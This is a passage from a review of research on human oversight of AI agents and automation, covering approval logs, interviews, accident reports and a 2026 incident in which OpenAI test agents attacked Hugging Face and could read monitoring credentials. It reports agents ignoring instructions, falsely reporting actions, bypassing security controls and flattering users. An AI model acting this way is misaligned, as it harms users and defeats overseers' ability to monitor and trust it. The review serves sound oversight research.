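Developers control the second link, so it deserves the most attention. If they never train on approvals from everyday use, the loop cannot start there, no matter how tired people get.

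One reply is that human ratings matter less and less because automated graders increasingly supply the training signal. A grader may be a program that runs tests or another AI model that compares answers, and neither gets tired. Automated grading weakens the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Where a test fully captures what people want, as in some mathematics, raters' biases hardly matter.

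The reward model in RLHF is already an automated grader, and it inherits the errors of the people whose choices it learned to predict. A grader that doesn't learn from ratings can also have weaknesses. Wen and colleagues' two simple tests were not subject to fatigue, but training against them still produced programs that fooled people. Mitchell and colleagues add that moving to AI feedback makes it harder to rely on human feedback as a corrective. Someone has to check that the grader rewards the right things, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a person who does this with an AI model's help may miss more of that model's mistakes.

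A developer could test the loop directly by training one copy of an agent on approvals people gave at the start of their sessions and another on approvals they gave at the end. If fresh reviewers then missed more planted errors in the second agent's work, the result would support Mitchell and colleagues' worry.

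## Studies of people overseeing AI at work

A developer could collect such approvals without recruiting anyone, because coding agents already log each approval, refusal and interruption. These logs cover far more work than any experiment could, and they record people doing their own jobs. Like most field data, though, they do not show whether people's decisions were right.

### Approvals and interruptions

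Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people's supervision of Claude Code changed as they gained experience with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval, which let it work without stopping for permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. The paper also measured how often users interrupted a turn, which is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping. People who had used the agent for around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

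Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring. On this reading, new users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This shift from being in the loop to being on the loop does not necessarily mean that users pay less attention.

Experienced users may interrupt the agent more often for reasons other than closer attention. A user who gets permission prompts can stop the agent by pressing "deny", but one who switches them off can only interrupt, so her interruptions would rise even if her attention never changed. Experienced users may also have longer turns, which give them more to interrupt. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, a typical message from a novice set off five actions and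 one from an expert set off twelve. If turns lengthen by that much as people gain experience with the agent, interruptions would fall from one in every 100 actions to one in every 133, even though they rise per turn. This comparison is rough, since expertise in a task is not the same as time spent with a tool, but it shows that the rate per turn is a poor measure of attention.

Users' reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In a large sample of interruptions classified by Claude, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns proceed without interruption. This could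 be neglect, or it could be appropriate if most turns need no correction.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. It sees the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. People may also be saving their attention for the plan, where their judgement matters most. The study of 400,000 sessions gives this second explanation some support, because people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An AI model classified the decisions from transcripts, and Anthropic could not see what happened to the work afterwards.

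Researchers cannot tell from the logs whether users are inattentive or are focusing where their attention is more useful. The 97% figure alone is consistent with careful review. A plan contains many choices that a user might want changed, so someone who read plans and prompts equally closely would still reject more plans. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher needs to know which approved actions were dangerous. The experiment with 1,053 testers provided that information, but only for people working outside their own projects. Even if the programmer with the sixtieth prompt is sensibly focusing on plans, she can still lose the folder, because the choice of which files to delete is usually made during execution.

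The approval rate also leaves out the decisions that people no longer make. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover an entire language interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. Some of these users may have been working on an isolated machine that held nothing valuable. But these settings seem to be better evidence than the 97% approval rate that people tire of prompts, since someone who reads prompts carefully has little reason to switch them off.

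Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose which mode to use, but the way sessions were selected could also bias the comparison. It covers only sessions that a safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Suppose that six of every 10,000 sessions of each kind involve serious harm, and that the system flags all six. If it flags 100 manual sessions in total and 250 automated ones, perhaps because automated sessions run longer and do more that looks odd, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common. Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind its system flagged, so outsiders cannot rule out this explanation.

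### What developers say they do

Logs do not record why someone approved a change, but an interviewer can ask. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most of whom used agents every day. They identified four forms of oversight work:

- setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of things it may never delete
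- planning the task together with the agent
- watching the agent while it runs
- reviewing what it produced

The developers put a lot of effort into planning because it saved them trouble later. They split large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. They rarely watched the agent run, and when they noticed trouble during a run, it was often from an indirect sign, such as the agent taking unusually long. This fits the interruptions that users made because Claude Code was slow or stuck, and it is some evidence against interpreting the logs as a sign of active monitoring. However, the developers gave their agents small, quick tasks, so there was little to watch.

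Review took up most of the discussion. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would depend on. Several complained that each correction meant reviewing everything again, since the agent might have changed something else. To cope, they used four shortcuts, each of which fails under particular conditions:

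| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | The agent departs from the plan, or makes a guess the plan did not mention |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests do not cover a requirement |
| Skimming the output and the agent's summary | The error looks ordinary, or the summary is wrong |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The reviewer has no independent way to notice a mistake |

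One developer had released a feature written in a programming language they had learned within the past month. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of the language. Someone in this position can reject the code but can't tell when to. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed, which is a check only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

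Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems too fast and complex to inspect fully. They are right that nobody can inspect everything, but some shortcuts are more acceptable than others. Someone who relies on tests can make that safer by improving the tests, while someone who trusts an agent because they don't know the language would have to learn it.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they describe older agents. The developers also described their own behavior, and they may not act as they say they do, like the pilots who shut down a healthy engine.

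### Three months of reviewing a teaching assistant

Faas and colleagues followed overseers for long enough to see their attitude change. Eight tutors oversaw a learning assistant that served 159 students of a statistics course, and each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. If all eight did only the minimum for twelve weeks, they would have commented on 480 of the 2,493 interactions.

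The tutors had a manageable workload and could decide how to do the task, but it bored them because they read long, similar conversations and kept writing the same comments. They also missed the contact with students that made the rest of their job worthwhile. One said the problem was that the task took time "for the wrong reasons". Over the semester, the tutors brought up the task less and less in their weekly meetings.

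After two months, the researchers changed the interface. The tutors most valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting cases with each other. Some had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels. They also liked receiving comments on their own feedback, but wanted them more often. The researchers revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' feedback. At least one tutor noticed the change, but a single revision did not convince them that their comments regularly mattered.

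The filter may reduce safety in a way the study did not measure. Tutors who pick the most stimulating conversations will enjoy the work more, but reviewers are then less likely to see errors in dull conversations. Assigning some conversations at random would keep part of the benefit and still let the teaching team estimate how often the assistant makes errors.

An interface alone could not solve two of the tutors' problems. It could show them the effect of their feedback only if someone regularly acted on it. Someone also had to decide how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another, and several asked for a common standard. Without one, it is unclear which of the tutors' judgements were mistakes. An interface can display a standard or reveal that tutors disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching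 team or the provider has to choose the standard.

There were few tutors, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks, so even the direction of some effects is uncertain. The tutors praised the sharing page for creating a sense of community, yet all but one rated the task as equally or less sociable afterwards. The study also measured how the work felt to the tutors but didn't count how many bad answers they caught.

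### Failures that users report

People complain about AI agents in public, and their complaints can reveal problems that a few interviews would miss. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used an AI model to search 163,487 posts on the discussion site Reddit for cases where an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. The model found 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 types. The most common were:

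- running on without making progress (15%)
- ignoring an explicit instruction (13%)
- departing from the expected or agreed course of action (12%)
- reporting actions that the agent had not taken (10%)

The last two undermine the developers' habits of judging work by the agent's plan and skimming its summary. Users also complained more than three times as often about agents that took a serious step without asking (276 cases) as about agents that asked too often (81). This does not show that users want more prompts, because someone annoyed by prompts can switch them off instead of posting a complaint.

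In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users each read scenarios illustrating five types of failure. They expected the more serious types to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between the average ratings of severity and noticeability. For example, they rated bypassing a security control as both serious and hard to notice. If these ratings are accurate, the failures that users catch by themselves will tend to be minor. But users may have rated a failure as serious partly because it was hidden, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type.

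The survey also shows that memory is an unreliable source. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery, 13 said they had experienced it, yet none of the 73 respondents had mentioned it when asked at the start to describe a failure. Only one of 14 said they had experienced an agent exposing private information, but people can report only the leaks they noticed.

Among users who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions, at 36% of the remedies they described. That seems a weak safeguard, because one of the most common complaints is that agents ignore instructions. People who had only imagined a failure more often proposed restricting the agent's permissions, which works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

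Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that people choose what to post and that most of the posts are about coding. Their AI model also missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people had labelled. The 23 types are therefore a useful list of what can go wrong, but the percentages do not show how often agents fail.

### Faster work and less thinking

People who oversee AI at work usually have other tasks, and AI may add to them. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work*, published in Harvard Business Review, they report that employees with AI tools worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. According to Gizmodo, the company offered the tools but did not require anyone to use them.

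Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for the university's business school, that people sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the natural pauses in their day disappeared. Some ran several agents at once while reviewing code or sitting in meetings. They described individual moments as exciting but felt busier and more stretched overall. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the pattern from his own work and called the gain in productivity exhausting.

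Both changes could weaken oversight. Mackworth's observers recovered completely after a half-hour break, and an employee who fills every break with prompts loses that chance to recover. Running several agents also divides her attention in the way that made people miss failures in Parasuraman's experiments. Ye warns that constant switching may impair judgement and increase errors, but this is an inference. The research is still in progress at a single company and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change AI caused.

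Surveys suggest people also think less critically when they trust the AI. In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people in office and professional jobs. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who had more confidence in their own ability reported more. Participants also described shifting from producing material to checking and combining what the AI produced. In a 2025 survey of 666 people in Britain, Michael Gerlich found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking.

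Neither survey can show that AI use reduces critical thinking, because people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Lee's participants also had to judge their own thinking, which is difficult when a task went smoothly. Such an effect is plausible, since the participants' reports fit Lee and See's account of trust and the laboratory results on complacency. But less thinking is harmful only where the AI is wrong, and the surveys did not measure whether it was.

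### Alerts that clinicians ignore

Long before AI agents, hospitals had an equivalent of approval fatigue, usually called alert fatigue, which is the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many of them. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the warning. Most of this software follows fixed rules and does not learn, but the doctor's position is much like that of a programmer approving an AI agent's actions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

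A high override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, but some medical researchers have checked whether the overrides were justified. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts from outpatient care in 2014. Clinicians overrode about half of them, and the researchers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy warnings and 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function. This difference, which an average would have hidden, suggests that a hospital should remove most of the allergy warnings and find out why doctors reject the kidney advice. These figures are based on expert opinions formed by reading records, not on measurements of harm.

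In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied the causes of alert fatigue among 112 primary care clinicians. Acceptance of reminders fell by about 30% with each additional reminder during a visit, and it was lower when more of the reminders were repeats. They found no evidence that a heavier workload in itself made clinicians accept fewer alerts, or that clinicians grew tired of a new alert over time. What is called fatigue may therefore be closer to learning that repeated alerts add no information. If the same holds for coding agents, removing uninformative prompts would help a programmer more than a rest would. However, the study was observational, and patients with more complicated conditions may trigger more reminders that a doctor has good reason to reject.

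Careful attention also cannot make up for inaccurate alerts. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on records from a Michigan hospital system. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only about one flag in eight was correct. A doctor who investigated every flag would have done a lot of unnecessary work and still received no warning about most patients with sepsis. The study covered only one hospital system, so results elsewhere may differ.

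### Do skills fade?

Bainbridge's prediction that people lose skills they no longer practise needs evidence from months or years of work. The best-known recent study comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after:

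| Period | AI used | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it still showed a fall after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who got used to the AI became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it.

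The study's main weakness is that it compares two periods, and other things may have changed between them. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The last row of the table also fits poorly with the deskilling explanation, because doctors using the AI in the second period found adenomas slightly less often than unaided doctors had in the first. That difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if a heavier workload or a different mix of patients had lowered detection for everybody.

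Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for a doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have searched less actively because they were used to the AI pointing things out. That would be closer to complacency than deskilling, and a hospital might correct it much faster. The result does not establish that doctors lost their ability, but it is a good reason to monitor unaided performance after introducing AI.

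In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues studied people with much longer exposure to automation, asking 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. This supports Bainbridge's worry about knowledge more than her worry about control skills, and knowledge is what an overseer mainly needs. But the researchers did not test the pilots before they had flown automated aircraft, so they could not measure how much ability each had lost.

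People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, though it covers only one short task. Some participants who asked the assistant for explanations learned much more than those who let it write the code, so the loss seems to depend partly on how people use AI.

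## Accident and incident investigations

An accident report can describe a single failure in much more detail than a log or a survey can. Several such reports concern people whose job was to catch an automated system's mistake or take over from it.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, uses software to track and classify objects on radar. In automatic operation it fires unless an operator vetoes the engagement, and ballistic missiles arrive so fast that the operator may have only seconds to do so. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* identifies one aircraft as American and the other as British.

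The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reports that the Patriot system had classified one friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when nobody has time to check each target. But in Iraq, the nine missiles appeared among some 41,000 friendly flights. Patriots shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000, yet friendly aircraft were two of the eleven targets in these engagements. When real threats are that rare, even a very low false alarm rate can lead to deaths.

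Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, makes a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. He wanted more restrictive rules for firing because no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so any aircraft overhead was almost certainly American or British. But a rule against shooting at aircraft would not have been enough, because the software had labelled these aircraft as missiles. Operators also needed some way to tell that the label was wrong.

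In the Patriot friendly fire incidents, the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer to identify themselves performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Weak links to other radars meant that a battery could be "very much alone". Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a cluttered display and false targets that simulator training did not cover. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. This sounds like deskilling, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

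Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew who shot down the British aircraft had about a minute to decide. A minute is enough time to check another source of information, but it helps little if the crew has none. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would help only if the identification system were also repaired and radars shared information, as the board also recommended. An operator who sees only the software's label can intervene but can't tell whether the label is wrong, and so has causal power without epistemic access. A programmer is in the same position when a permission prompt repeats her AI agent's mistake.

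### Air France 447

Unlike Patriot's automation, which kept control when it should have yielded to a person, the automation on Air France flight 447 handed control to people who were not ready for it. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left two co-pilots at the controls when the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

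The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed. One display showed the speed falling from about 275 knots to 60, and it stayed wrong for 29 seconds. The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, so the aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The co-pilot partly corrected the climb, but 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose. The co-pilot kept raising it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell into the sea, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

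The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned it. The warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalling, just as all the recorded speeds became invalid. About half a minute later, the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response. The speeds became valid again, and the warning came back. This feedback was badly misleading for a confused pilot, because the warning stayed silent while he held the nose up and sounded when he lowered it. The cockpit also had no direct display of the angle at which the wings met the air.

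The BEA attributed the violent first movements to the "startle effect" and, according to FlightGlobal, thought a lack of training in high-altitude handling had made them worse. Yet all three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. Practising the drill for a fault helps only if the crew recognise the fault when it happens. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, when the aircraft was already falling, so he had to work out what was happening without having seen how it began.

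According to AVweb's summary, the European aviation safety agency had already analysed cases of iced probes and confirmed that they were serious, but decided not to make airlines replace the probes. Flying quotes the BEA's description of the crew's final state as "the total loss of cognitive control of the situation". Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to "loss of situation awareness" could also be made to this phrase on its own. The misleading alarm and the gaps in training explain more about the accident. The out-of-the-loop problem probably contributed too, but a single flight cannot show that pilots who had been flying by hand would have done better.

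### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat in the driver's seat. She was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator. These are the main events in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

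| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification several times, discarding the object's earlier positions each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Still looking down |
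| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she takes the wheel | Begins to steer |

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. By the time the operator looked up, it was too late to stop the car, because stopping from 44 miles an hour took 2.1 seconds even with full braking.

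Uber had made the operator's attention more important by removing other protections. Its engineers held back emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a crash, the system would not brake hard even to reduce the impact. In signal detection terms, the engineers had set a strict criterion for the car and relied on the operator to catch what it missed. They did not design the system to alert her when it first predicted a collision, so she had to notice the emergency herself.

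Uber also had the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off in automated mode, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with this braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic, but independent tests also supported this kind of braking.

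About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator also took over recording unusual events on a tablet. The NTSB may be too confident that a second operator would have added a layer of safety, because in laboratory research on automation bias, a second person in the cockpit did not reduce errors. But a second operator would probably have objected to the first watching a television show.

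A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Even so, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had evidence that the problem went beyond one careless person. The operator in the crash had never received a reprimand and had recently earned a performance reward. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The Volvo Cars experiment showed that such reminders can bring people's eyes back to the road without making them understand that they need to act.

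### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Unlike Uber, which left its assumptions about the operator largely unexamined, Boeing wrote down how it expected 737 MAX pilots to respond to a fault. The aircraft's MCAS function pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

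On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The plane's automated MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few pushes, as they had the earlier ones, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

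NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares these flights with Boeing's safety assessment:

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement | Warnings about a stall and about conflicting speeds and altitudes appeared as well |
| Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls | Both crews responded, but MCAS activated again |
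| Pilots would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved | Neither crew did so at the first movement. The Ethiopian crew apparently used its cut-off switches later, but the aircraft stayed out of balance, and the switches seem to have been back on shortly before the crash |

Boeing had tested its assumptions in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor that might trigger the movement. The test pilots therefore faced one clear symptom, whereas the airline pilots had to notice it among several alarms. The NTSB compares the airline pilots' situation with that of the Air France crew, for whom a series of failure messages made the problem harder to identify.

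Because Boeing expected a prompt response, it rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and this rating determines how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training must be. An untested belief about people can therefore justify leaving out a technical safeguard. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed such assumptions, although a 2002 study by the agency and the industry had already found the available methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory. A company that approves an AI agent because "the user will refuse dangerous commands" is making the same kind of assumption, although Anthropic's testers refused just 13.6% of such commands.

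The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not analyse the pilots' actions, as its chairman stresses in AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The NTSB's findings show that Boeing tested the wrong situation, but not what share of crews would have coped with the situation it should have tested.

### AI agents in 2026

People had seconds or minutes to react in the four accidents, but the company responsible for the best-documented AI agent incident of 2026 took about a week to realise what had happened. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when their agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were running under reduced safeguards.

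*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows what each company noticed and when. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an attack by autonomous agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack without realising that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI discovered an attack on one of its internal systems and began to cancel the affected credentials. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to help cancel that company's credentials. OpenAI connected the two incidents only after Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

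OpenAI learned with the victim's help that it was the source, seven days after the attack ended. The delay looks more like a failure to connect information that different people held than a lapse of vigilance. But the timeline records only what the companies knew, so it doesn't show whether an employee dismissed an alert or never received one.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, so overseers cannot assume that their monitoring tools are out of an agent's reach. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour by its agents.

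In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) states that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is plausible, but a test on a known attack measures only hits, not false alarms. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. The automatic pause follows Bainbridge's advice to stop a process where stopping does little harm, and it works even if the person alerted is asleep.

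Outside reviewers have examined only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the following week, which matters more as evidence about human monitoring because people failed to recognise the attack then.

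Another incident took longer to emerge. An AI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, but this became known only in August, at least six weeks later. These dates do not show what caused the delay.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes what happens when a complex system fails and the person nearest to it takes the blame, despite having had little power to prevent the failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisations behind it at a person's expense. Air France 447 was one of her examples. The term combines two claims, that the person was blamed and that they had little control, and either can be true without the other.

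The second claim fits the Patriot operators well, since they had little time and poor information, but the first fits them less well. Raytheon, which builds the Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report showed the system had performed as designed. Such a statement encourages people to look for fault elsewhere, but the Board had criticised the design, the identification system and the communication links.

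At Tempe, the blame fell much as Elish would predict. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but its probable cause finding begins with her failure to watch the road and lists Uber's decisions as contributing factors. Yet she could probably have prevented the death by doing her job. It seems fair to blame her for watching television and to blame the company for a system in which one person's foreseeable lapse was enough to kill someone. The concept of the moral crumple zone is a useful warning against blaming only the operator, but it does not show that she was blameless.

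The 737 MAX crashes show that blame can also shift away from the person closest to the accident. After the Lion Air crash, the regulator first responded by giving pilots more detailed instructions for the existing procedure, which left the burden on them. The second crash made that response hard to defend, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had misled the regulator about MCAS. Blame is more divided in the Air France case. The co-pilots' actions turned a brief loss of airspeed readings into a disaster, but they were reacting to misleading alarms and instruments.

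### Hindsight and the missing successes

Anyone who reads an accident report already knows the outcome. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them what happened next. Those who were told the outcome judged it more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, an effect called hindsight bias. A related bias affects how experts judge conduct. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been injured. The reviewers rated the same care as appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was described as permanent than when it was described as temporary.

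Hindsight bias can lead investigators to overestimate what an overseer should have noticed. Axios refers to "warning signs" before the Hugging Face attack, but an investigator would also have to count similar signs that led to nothing to know whether OpenAI's staff should have recognised them. Investigators can reduce the bias by establishing what was visible at the time. In Tempe, the police drove the car towards an officer with a bicycle under the same lighting, and the NTSB allowed for the curve that would have delayed even an attentive driver.

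Even with better reconstruction, a selection problem remains because accident files leave out the emergencies that operators resolved. Fifty accidents could result from 5,000 emergencies of which operators resolved 99%, or from 100 emergencies of which they resolved half, and the accident files would look the same. Records can even count a useful intervention as a failure. In one of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented something much worse, but the event still appears in the list of crashes.

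Human intervention succeeded on the Lion Air flight immediately before the fatal one, when a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. The stall warning activated at take-off and continued for the whole flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew countered it several times before they noticed the pattern. The captain then used the cut-off switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor, restored it, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

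Even these pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, because they took time to work out what was wrong. The captain's brief test with the switches may have helped by confirming the diagnosis. According to Indonesia's final report, a third pilot was also in the cockpit, so the crew may have had more attention to spare than usual. The NTSB's account says that after landing, the captain told an engineer about the alerts for speed, altitude and control pressure, but it does not mention him reporting the repeated nose-down movements. The aircraft took off the next morning with the fault still present.

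## Design methods and how far they have been tested

Boeing's engineers tested an assumption about pilots without simulating the faulty sensor the pilots would have to deal with. Designers have several methods for working out in advance what people will need to notice, decide and do. Engineers have used some of these methods for decades in aviation and nuclear power, but researchers have tried few of them on people who oversee AI.

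### Studying the work

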